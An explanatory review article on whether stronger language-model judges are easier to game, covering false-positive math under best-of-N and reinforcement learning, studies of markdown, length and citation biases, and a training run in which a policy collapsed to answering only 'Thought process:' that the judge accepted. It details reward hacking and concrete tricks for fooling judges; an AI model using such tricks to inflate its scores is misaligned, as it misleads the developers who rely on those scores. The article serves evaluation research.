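# Whether stronger language-model judges are more vulnerable to gaming than weaker ones

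## What it means to game a judge, and what makes a judge stronger

A language-model judge is a language model that reads an answer, usually one written by another model, and scores it, accepts or rejects it, or compares it with a second answer and picks the better one. Developers use judges to rank competing systems, to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward when they train a model, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. But a system selected or trained on a judge's scores can score higher without getting any better, which researchers call gaming the judge, or reward hacking. One hypothesis holds that stronger judges are easier to game than weaker or open ones because formatting and presentation influence their judgments more. Experiments relevant to this hypothesis have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers use "stronger" to mean different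 things.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a judge accepting a wrong answer. A small language model had to solve a school arithmetic problem: Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, so how many did they draw altogether? The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge was a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). It was given the problem and the solution, then asked, "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." It scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. The model that writes the answers and trains on the judge's scores is called the policy, and the answer being judged is called the candidate.

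### One answer or two, with or without a key

Wang's judge looks at one candidate at a time, which is pointwise scoring. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two candidates and picks one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses a typical pairwise prompt, which shows a user's request and two responses, asks "Which response better serves the user's request?" and allows A, B or a tie. Pairwise judges are known to be influenced by the order of the responses, so Han and Kim ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same response won both times. Their five judges gave consistent verdicts on 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons. A response can also win a pairwise comparison without being good, since both responses may be wrong.

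Judges also differ in whether they are given the correct answer. Wang's judge was not, so its judging was reference-free. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) studied reference-based judging. Each judge received a trivia question, a list of acceptable short answers and a candidate answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". This task is close to matching, whereas a judge without a reference has to work out the correct answer itself, which makes it much easier for a fluent argument for a wrong answer to succeed. Commit-first judging, in which the judge fixes its own answer before using the candidate, is meant to provide some of the benefit of a reference when there isn't one. Even with a reference, some judges in the trivia experiment rejected candidates that matched an acceptable answer word for word.

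### Errors, and when an error becomes gaming

A judge's true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Most judges give each answer a score, and whoever runs the judge sets a threshold above which an answer passes. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so two judges' false-positive rates are comparable only if their true-positive rates are equal. Wang therefore set each judge's threshold, before any training, so that it accepted 80% of right answers. At that setting, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smallest policy's wrong answers, the 3-billion one about 27%, and the 1.5-billion one 45%.

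Gaming a judge means raising its score without raising the quality that the score stands for. A false positive alone is not gaming. The wrong sum of 31 may have been an ordinary slip that the judge missed. It becomes part of gaming if selection or training makes such answers more common because the judge accepts them, whether or not the policy intends it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts as hacking only the rise in accepted wrong answers from the start of training, which excludes the errors a judge makes from the outset.

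The gaming rate is the share of cases in which a bad answer gets a good verdict, and a published figure depends on which cases are in the denominator. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and the judge accepts 10 of the wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* divides by all 100 answers, which would give 10%.

To tell gaming from improvement, an experimenter needs a held-out test of correctness that neither the judge nor the optimiser has access to. Wang used 200 mathematics problems with known answers. In runs that trained the smallest policy against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers to these problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Someone with only the judge's scores would have thought the model was getting steadily better at mathematics.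 Gaming is hard to prove for essays or advice because they have no answer key.

### Why a small error rate matters under selection

A judge that is wrong about one in twenty bad answers may well be good enough for scoring a fixed set of answers, but not under optimisation pressure, meaning repeated selection or training on the judge's scores.

The mildest form is prompt selection, where a developer or an automated agent tries many versions of an instruction and keeps the one that scores best. Even this can cause trouble. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents whose edits overfitted to the judge's phrasing, including one that broke no rules and was "semantically vacuous, and metrically triumphant". The paper also reports a problem with tuning the judge. Its developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of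 the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

Best-of-N selection goes further: the policy generates N candidates and the developer keeps those the judge scores highest. Consider a question that the policy cannot solve, so that all N candidates are wrong. If the judge accepts each wrong answer with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

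1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f at 5% and 16 candidates, this is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% lowers it to about 15%, but with 64 candidates it rises to 47%. Holding the risk at 5% with 16 candidates would require a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. When the policy cannot solve a question, sampling more candidates only gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that repeated sampling helps when the verifier is near perfect, and that a weak verifier limits the whole process.

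Reinforcement learning applies the most pressure. In Wang's set-up, the policy writes eight answers to a problem, the judge scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Each step covers eight problems, so the judge scores 9,600 answers over 150 steps. If half of those were wrong, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would reward wrong answers 240 times, and each reward would push the policy towards writing similar answers.

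The formula wrongly assumes that a judge's errors are independent. Sixteen answers from one policy to one question tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misses a mistake once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, a judge accepts every wrong answer on 5% of questions and none on the others. Its average false-positive rate is 5%, and so is the chance that at least one wrong answer gets through, whether N is 1 or 16. When N is 16, an average rate of 5% is therefore compatible with a chance anywhere from 5% to 56%, depending on how the errors cluster. They probably do cluster. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge is close to its accuracy at solving the same problems (56.6% and 54.6% for GPT-4o), which suggests that a judge is least reliable on the questions it could not answer itself.

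Clustering also makes asking several judges a less effective remedy. Han and Kim looked at comparisons on which three judges from different companies each picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Each comparison had only one vote, so some of the excess must come from voters who chose the worse response. The data cannot separate these voters' mistakes from errors that the judges share.

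The formula also omits two things that have opposite effects. When some of the policy's candidates are right, a wrong one that the judge accepts does harm only if it outscores them. But f changes during training, because the policy drifts towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. How far it drifts depends on what the policy writes at first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a judge deliberately built to accept any answer that lacked the box in which models usually put their final result on maths problems. One policy exploited the flaw from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never came to exploit the flaw.

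### Three meanings of "stronger"

Judge strength can mean size within a model family, such as Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters compared with the 8-billion version. This is the cleanest comparison because the two models share most of their design and training data. It is less clean for commercial families because their makers rarely publish sizes, so "larger" mostly means the more expensive tier.

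Strength can also mean accuracy as a judge, which has to be measured on a test with known answers, such as *JudgeBench*. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and asked judges to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A judge had to give the same verdict when the two answers were swapped, so an inconsistent judge could score below 50%.

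"Stronger" can also mean that the judge is a frontier commercial model rather than an open one that anyone can download. This is the least precise of the three meanings, because it combines size and accuracy with the company's whole method of training.

The meanings of "stronger" overlap, but less than one might expect. On *JudgeBench*, the commercial GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the open Llama-3.1 405B scored 56.9%, though GPT-4o had written the pairs, which made them especially hard for it. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 70.6% to 80.9% when it reasoned for longer before its verdict, with no change in size. A reward model (one trained specifically to score answers) built on Llama-3.1 8B reached 62.3%, against 40.9% for the ordinary 8B model. Experimenters who reach opposite conclusions about whether the stronger judge is easier to fool may therefore have varied different things.

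### Why people choose strong judges anyway

Stronger judges are usually better at grading ordinary answers, which no one has optimised against the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts an early finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat. Results like this made the use of language models as judges popular. The same paper cites two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters, so a judge's consistency is not good evidence that it agrees with people.

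In 2024, Thakur and colleagues ran the most careful of the early comparisons. They tested thirteen judges, eleven language models and two simple string-matching rules, on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. They chose trivia because humans rarely disagree about it, and their three annotators agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time. They measured the judges with Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Humans scored 96. Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo scored 87 or 88, and no other judge came close. Llama-3 8B scored 59 even though its raw agreement was above 80%, which shows that raw agreement can make a judge look much better than it is. Judges that were less aligned with humans tended to produce more false positives.

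The older Llama-2 family was an exception in that experiment. Its 13-billion-parameter judge agreed with humans better than its 70-billion-parameter judge did (74 against 69). The larger judge was still moderately good at judging real answers, but it also accepted a significant number of candidates that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

Those models are old now, but the general pattern has held up. On *JudgeBench*, Llama-3.1 scored 40.9%, 52.3% and 56.9% at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues gave seven open judges the same written criteria and prompts. They used the judges' scores to predict which answers had won a bounty from users on two question-and-answer sites, one for mathematics and one for programming. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance of ranking a random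 winner above a random non-winner, where 0.5 is guessing. Going from Llama-3.1 8B to 70B raised the AUC from 0.659 to 0.686 for mathematics and from 0.722 to 0.745 for programming.

These gains are modest, and they shrink further when the prediction also uses simple program checks such as length (0.705 to 0.711, and 0.757 to 0.772). Larger judges were not always better, since Gemma-4, with 31 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on both sites. On another task, predicting which public comments a US agency had responded to, the order of the judges did not follow capability at all.

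Han and Kim provide the clearest recent counter-evidence. They had five commercial judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Agreement with the users' votes beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.22 for Sonnet 5.5, but 0.27 for the much cheaper Haiku 4.5 and 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, Arena votes record which answer users liked, not which was correct. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but note that their data do not test this. If they are right, the result is evidence against the idea that stronger judges are more influenced by formatting, but it would support that idea if the larger judges just have stronger preferences of their own.

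### Three ways to measure vulnerability

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) argues that rating judges only by accuracy or by correlation with human preferences can hide the quirks of individual judges. Of the four models it compared, three were biased towards longer responses and one was not. Experimenters have measured vulnerability more directly in three ways.

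One measure is the size of a judge's preference on matched pairs. The experimenter writes the same content twice, for example as plain paragraphs and as a list with markdown headings, and records how much the judge favours one version. A preference shows that format can sway the judge, but not how much harm this can do, because a judge that favours lists may still reject a list that is wrong.

Another measure is the error rate on fixed bad answers, such as a bare "Yes" or "Sure". Every acceptance is a definite mistake, and the test is easy to repeat across many judges, but it covers only attacks that someone thought of in advance.

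The last is how far training can exploit the judge. Wang measures this as the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training and FPR is the rate later on. It is 0 if training has made the judge no worse and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. Against the smallest policy, the false-positive rate of the 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.16 to 0.47, a fooled fraction of about 0.37. For the 1.5-billion judge the rate went from 0.45 to 0.99, and the fooled fraction was close to 1. This measure is nearest to what developers actually worry about, since training can find weaknesses that nobody listed and can combine several mild preferences into one strong effect. It is also the most expensive, and its result belongs to the policy and the training recipe as much as to the judge.

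### The hypothesis, and the best reasons on each side

The hypothesis concerns two judges that differ in strength, in one stated sense, and are given the same task, prompt and optimisation pressure. It predicts that the stronger judge's scores will rise further above what a held-out check supports. The proposed mechanism is that stronger judges have stronger format preferences, which policies exploit. The prediction and the mechanism need separate tests, because a judge could have strong format preferences and still be hard to fool about substance.

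The best reason to think stronger judges are more vulnerable to gaming is that they respond to more features of a text. Tone, structure, apparent rigour and the handling of objections can all affect a stronger judge's score, while a weak judge may respond to little beyond length and a few keywords. A policy can change any of these features without improving the answer, so a stronger judge gives it more ways to raise its score. Spangher and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they predicted which short stories readers had upvoted, program checks alone gave an AUC of 0.612. Adding the verdicts of the weakest judge, Llama-3.1 8B, raised it only to 0.619, while adding those of Gemma-4 31B raised it to 0.660. The stronger judge was evidently picking up more of what was in the stories. But real readers had rewarded these features, and no one had written the stories to please a judge, so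 the result shows sensitivity and only weakly suggests exploitability.

But a stronger judge also detects more errors, and a policy benefits from a feature only if the judge misses what is wrong with the rest of the answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by padding the worse of two answers to about twice its length and measuring how often the judge chose the better answer both with and without the padding. On a set of hard items, the larger judge did so more often in all three model families: 84.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69.0% for Haiku 4.5, 70.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.4% for Flash, and 20.4% for GPT-4o and 10.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

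Whether a stronger judge is easier to game depends on which grows faster with strength: the number of features that can sway it or its ability to discount them. There is no obvious reason to expect the same answer for every model family. Li and colleagues tested judges on *JudgeBench* and on a version with deliberately biasing material added to the response pairs. In two families the larger judge lost less accuracy: 30 points on average for Sonnet against 47 for Haiku, and 11 for Gemini Pro against 16 for Flash. In the third family the larger judge lost more, with GPT-4o dropping 39 points and GPT-4o-mini 29. GPT-4o's higher starting accuracy explains only part of that gap, because on the knowledge questions both GPT judges started at 60.7%, and GPT-4o fell to 22.9% while GPT-4o-mini fell to 26.3%.

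## Markdown preference measured in five judges

The hypothesis assumes that stronger judges have stronger format preferences, which matched pairs can test directly. Soumik (2026) used such pairs in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same title as the paper on the trivia experiment by Thakur and colleagues. Soumik's paper first measures how biased the judges are, but most of it compares ways of correcting that bias.

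Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. It wrote each answer in two versions, one in markdown (symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. Each judge read the question and both versions and replied A, B or "tie". Since the content was the same, "tie" was the right verdict. Markdown came first in all the original pairs, so Soumik repeated every comparison in the opposite order and averaged the results, giving 100 verdicts per judge.

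The bias score is

b = P(prefers markdown) − P(prefers plain).

The score is 1 for a judge that always picks markdown, −1 for one that always picks prose, and 0 for one that favours neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, the open model Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. On pairs of identical answers, no judge's bias towards one position exceeded 0.04, so format affected the judges' choices more than order did.

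GPT-4o's low score is a little misleading, because a judge can score zero by always answering "tie" or by picking each format half the time. On a subsample of 30 pairs, GPT-4o picked markdown 53% of the time and prose 40%, so it called very few ties. It preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45) and slightly for coding (−0.15), and markdown for the other three topics (+0.35 to +0.40). A policy that learned to match its format to the topic could therefore gain more from GPT-4o than its average score indicates. However, each topic score is based on only 20 verdicts, so some of these preferences may be noise.

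### From bias score to win share

The bias score is easier to interpret as a win share, meaning the share of comparisons that the markdown version wins, with ties counted as half. The three possible verdicts have probabilities that add up to 1, so

P(prefers markdown) + ½ P(tie) = (1 + b)/2.

Markdown's win share is 0.88 when b is 0.76, 0.70 when b is 0.40, and 0.55 when b is 0.10. With an unbiased judge, it would be 0.50.

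A preference for markdown can distort a ranking even if format decides only some comparisons. Two equally good systems, one of which writes in markdown, might give equivalent answers to 30% of questions and each win half of the rest on merit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the markdown system would then win 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 61% of all comparisons. It would win 56% with Llama and 51.5% with GPT-4o.

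If markdown is easier to read, a judge that prefers it isn't making a mistake. To check whether it is, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the humans. The two readers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, which suggests that people don't have much of a shared preference. Two readers are very few, especially when one of them designed the experiment. But Soumik gives the human figure a margin of error of 13 points either way, which is not enough to raise it to the rates of Gemini or Claude.

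The judges' preferences also varied with topic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing, where headings and bullet points seldom help. The judges may therefore prefer Markdown partly because it is really useful in some answers, but apply that preference too rigidly.

### Did the stronger judges have the stronger preference?

If "stronger" means frontier commercial rather than open, the result mostly supports the premise that stronger judges are more vulnerable. Three of the four commercial judges had a stronger markdown preference than Llama, and GPT-4o had a weaker one. But Llama was the only open model tested and can't represent all of them, and the gap between it and the three commercial judges is uncertain. By a rough calculation that counts each of the 50 questions once, the margin of error is up to 0.25 either way for Llama's score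 and 0.18 for Gemini Pro's. On the 30 pairs that the humans also read, Llama scored slightly higher than Claude. Llama picked markdown 73% of the time and prose 3% (b = 0.70), while Claude picked markdown 83% of the time and prose 17% (b = 0.66).

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Flash are the only two judges from the same model family, and their scores of 0.76 and 0.72 are too close to tell apart at this sample size.

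The best support for the premise comes from the judges' accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. On *JudgeBench*, which has known right answers, the three judges with strong markdown preferences were right 80% to 84% of the time, and Llama and GPT-4o about 67%. (Tan and colleagues' lower figure for GPT-4o came from their stricter scoring rule.) The pattern disappeared on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers. There the five judges were almost level, and Llama and GPT-4o were slightly ahead when measured by agreement beyond chance. With only five judges, the link between accuracy and markdown preference could also be a coincidence of who trained them.

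| Judge | b for markdown | Win share of markdown | b for length | Accuracy on *JudgeBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 0.88 | +0.40 | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 0.86 | +0.24 | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.84 | −0.12 | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 0.70 | +0.44 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 0.55 | −0.04 | 66.7% |

Length preference puts the judges in a different order. Soumik paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with versions nearly three times as long that elaborated without adding facts. Here b is positive if the judge prefers the longer answer. Llama, the open judge, had the strongest preference for length, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. Claude does not choose shorter answers regardless of content, though. When Soumik cut answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges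 chose the longer version at least 88% of the time. Format preference is therefore not a single trait that rises with judge strength, and measuring only length would have made the open judge look the most biased.

The measured preference also depends on the method. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two ordinary MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and found correlations below 0.011 for every judge, including Llama. Longer answers also differ in content, so this correlation doesn't isolate length as Soumik's pairs do. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with a markdown test. Judges compared a statement with the same statement behind a markdown bullet, and the style score depended on the statement's length.

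### Older and newer judges

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer models have since superseded all five judges. No one seems to have published a repeat of the markdown test on judges from late 2026. Related experiments from before and after Soumik's tests suggest that the relation between a judge's strength and its format preference changes from one generation of models to the next.

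In *From Lists to Emojis* (September 2024), which predates four of Soumik's five judges, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers containing a particular feature, removed the feature and asked judges which version was better. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted ties as half a win, so their figures are directly comparable with the win shares above. GPT-4 Turbo gave bold text a win share of 89.5% and lists 75.8%. Four of six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters favored bold text more than GPT-4 Turbo did, with win shares of up to 99.3%, and three favored lists more.

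GPT-4 Turbo favoured a wider range of features than most of the open models, which comes closer to supporting the hypothesis. It gave all six features that Zhang and colleagues tested (bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone) win shares of at least 75%. Most of the open models had no preference for several of these features or preferred answers without them; one gave emojis a win share of 15%. But the open Skywork-Critic, with 8 billion parameters, also gave all six win shares of at least 75%. The open models were mostly reward models or had other special training in comparing answers, so the comparison reflects training as much as strength.

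The closest recent evidence is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open Qwen3.8-27B, along with GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers started with pairs in which one answer was better, then altered one of the two. In the length test, both answers reached the right result but one was less clear, and GPT-4 Turbo padded one of them with redundant sentences.

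When Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer, its share of verdicts rose by 13 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by 1 to 4 points with the five 2026 judges. When they padded the better answer instead, its share rose by 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by 10 to 19 points with the 2026 judges. That drop was largest with GPT-6.1 Sol (19 points) and smallest with the open Qwen model (10), though Gemini's was nearly the same as Qwen's (11). The newer judges therefore still react to length, but in the opposite direction, even though the prompt told them to ignore it. It is debatable whether this is a bias, since redundant sentences do make an answer worse.

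The effect of invented citations reversed in the same way. Adding one to the worse answer gained it 12 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but lost it 14 to 36 points with the 2026 judges. In 2024, a policy could have benefited from padding and fake references with some judges, but with these newer ones it would do better to leave them out.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found less length bias in more accurate judges. They added a fixed, innocuous padding text to answers in LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. They measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for the much more accurate MiniMax models. The Qwen judge was right only 46% of the time even without padding, so the gap may partly reflect its inability to do the task.

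### Where format preferences come from

Some of the preference comes from people. Zhang and colleagues analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Voters also favoured bold text and lists. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that the human annotators behind MT-Bench chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Longer answers are often more complete, so these votes don't show that people like length for its own sake. But a model trained to predict the votes can learn to favour longer answers even when they aren't more complete.

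The preference seems to be stronger in judges than in people. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically favoured bold, lists and length more than human voters did, and that it also favoured emojis and links, which the voters did not. In about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that used GPT-4 as its judge, the winning answers averaged 325 words and the losing ones 239.

Very little data can give a reward model a preference for lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues took human-style preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 and deleted every example containing either format. A reward model trained on the rest gave lists a win share of 51%, almost exactly neutral. They then added pairs in which the winning answer had a list and the losing one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the win share of lists rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of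 bold pairs raised the win share of bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

A reward model learns this kind of shortcut quickly because format is easy to detect and perfectly predicts the winner in the added pairs. Content quality is much harder to learn from labels that only identify the winner.

Training a policy on the reward model makes it use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3 8B write five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy to prefer the best. They did this with each of four reward models. The policy already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four runs made it use more, even the run whose reward model was trained without added biased pairs. Their explanation is that a policy can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content.

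This probably explains much of the markdown preference in chatbots that people use as judges. Developers train a chatbot on human preferences or on a reward model, the chatbot learns that structured answers score higher, and someone then asks it which of two answers is better. Longer or more intensive training of this kind could make a model more capable and also strengthen its preference for markdown, which would fit the three high scores in Soumik's experiment. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies don't publish their training data.

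If training causes format preference, however, the preference need not rise with a judge's strength, because developers can train it away or add to it in a model of any size. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* suggests that differences in training explain why one of its four judges had no length bias. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that its makers had retrained on data meant to remove several biases. The retrained model had a weaker preference for bold text than the original, but the win share for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

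Lukassen and colleagues recently compared Qwen3.8-27B with two judges of the same size, which developers had built by training Qwen further to return a probability for each verdict instead of text. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the original model changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, and the two derived judges changed 26 and 27. The derived judges also received the question in a different form and gave no explanation, which may account for some of the difference.

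### Whether a preference lets a worse answer win

A policy games the judge if it wins more comparisons by adding bullet points to an otherwise unchanged answer. This gaming matters much more if formatting can also make a bad answer beat a good one, but matched pairs can't test that.

A simple model shows how a judge's accuracy and markdown preference together affect how often the worse answer wins. Suppose a judge picks the better of two plainly formatted answers 95% of the time, so the odds that the worse one wins are 5 to 95. If format and quality influence the verdict independently, putting only the worse answer in markdown multiplies these odds by w/(1 − w), where w is the share of comparisons that markdown wins when the content is equal. The Bradley–Terry model, on which many reward models are based, has this form. For w = 0.88, the multiplier is 7.3 and the worse answer wins 28% of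 the time. If a second judge picks the better plain answer only 75% of the time but has a weaker markdown preference, with w = 0.70, the multiplier is 2.3 and the worse answer wins 44% of the time.

In this example, the judge with the stronger format preference is harder to fool with a bad answer because its greater accuracy more than offsets that preference. Markdown still raises the worse answer's chance of winning by 23 percentage points with this judge, compared with 19 with the other. The more accurate judge therefore has the lower gaming rate but is slightly more exploitable if one counts only the increase. The accuracies of 95% and 75% are made up, and other values would give other results, so b alone can't show which judge is more vulnerable to gaming.

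Soumik's results on LLMBar fit the idea that accuracy can outweigh preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash had the strongest markdown preferences but were also the most accurate on these pairs, at 83.5% and 80%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74%, GPT-4o 73%, and Llama 66.5%. Because some errors were ties, Gemini Pro chose the superficially appealing answer in at most 16.5% of cases, and Llama in up to 33.5%. These answers are not always appealing because of their formatting, so this tests resistance to attractive bad answers in general. Still, Soumik's markdown scores would have wrongly predicted which judge was most susceptible to them.

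Reward models from 2024 show that style can decide the outcome if a judge is weak enough on content. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs right and wrong answers and varies how elaborate each one is. The right answer is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the hard ones. A reward model based on Mistral 7B chose correctly in 88.6% of the easy comparisons and 34.9% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

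The benchmark also includes two reward models, each with a 13-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version of each did better on the hard comparisons by about five points (50.7% against 46.2%, and 45.4% against 40.1%). For one of the two models, the larger version was also much more sensitive to style. Its accuracy fell by 33 points from easy to hard comparisons, compared with 15 points for the smaller version. As in the worked example, it reacted more strongly to style but chose the wrong answer less often.

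Reasoning can make a judge more consistent without any change in its size. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had a model lengthen the worse answer in each pair, then gave the pairs to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to judge. Its consistency score was 73.9% when it answered directly and 83.5% when it reasoned first.

*Turning Bias into Bugs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that style changes that preserved meaning succeeded against a range of judges more than 65% of the time. That makes style a practical weakness, but the figure doesn't compare open and commercial judges. Settling the matter would take an experiment that adds only markdown to wrong answers and reports how often each of several current open and commercial judges then prefers them. No such experiment seems to have been published.

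The best clue to whether format will matter is how close the two answers are. Lukassen and colleagues could examine this in the judges that return probabilities, which show how sure a judge was before the alteration. In most of their tests, alterations reversed 30% of the verdicts that a judge had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation on the better answer overturned even confident verdicts. On many prompts, an alteration also moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict, which would affect a reward but not a ranking.

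In training, a judge often compares answers of nearly equal quality, because a policy's answers to one question tend to resemble each other. If one answer in a group has headings and bullet points, even a mild preference for that format can determine which answer training reinforces. The effect should level off once all the policy's answers use markdown, because the judge can no longer use it to tell them apart. Padding has no such limit, so a preference for length may be more dangerous than one for markdown in a judge like Llama 3.3.

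## Answers without content, tested on judges of different sizes

A cruder test than changing an answer's format is to give the judge an answer with no content, so that every acceptance is an error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They also gave the judges the correct answer, which should have made the task trivial, but many judges still accepted a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter judge made this error about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter one.

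### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions with known answers. The policy wrote four answers to each question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each one with the reference answer and replied YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words).

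Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's replies.

Models often begin an answer with phrases like these, and a policy that samples many answers probably sometimes stops there. Since training favours answers that score above the group's average, the fragment spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the judge accepted 30% of one type of empty reply and 26% of the policy's answers overall, and the reply did not spread. A reply that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns more reward on average than an honest attempt at almost any hard question.

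### Ten replies and five benchmarks

To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues chose ten fixed replies. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

They submitted each reply as an answer to every question in five benchmarks. Three were mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 high-school problems) and AIME (933 olympiad-level problems). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000), were more general.

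The general-purpose judges all received the same prompt, which contained the question, the reply, the reference answer, and instructions to compare only the final answers and output NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. A reply without content should therefore always get a NO, so the false-positive rate is the share of these replies that a judge accepted.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one benchmark | Agreement with humans (κ) | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
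|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 | 94.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 | 80.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 | 94.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported | 95.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported | 95.0% |

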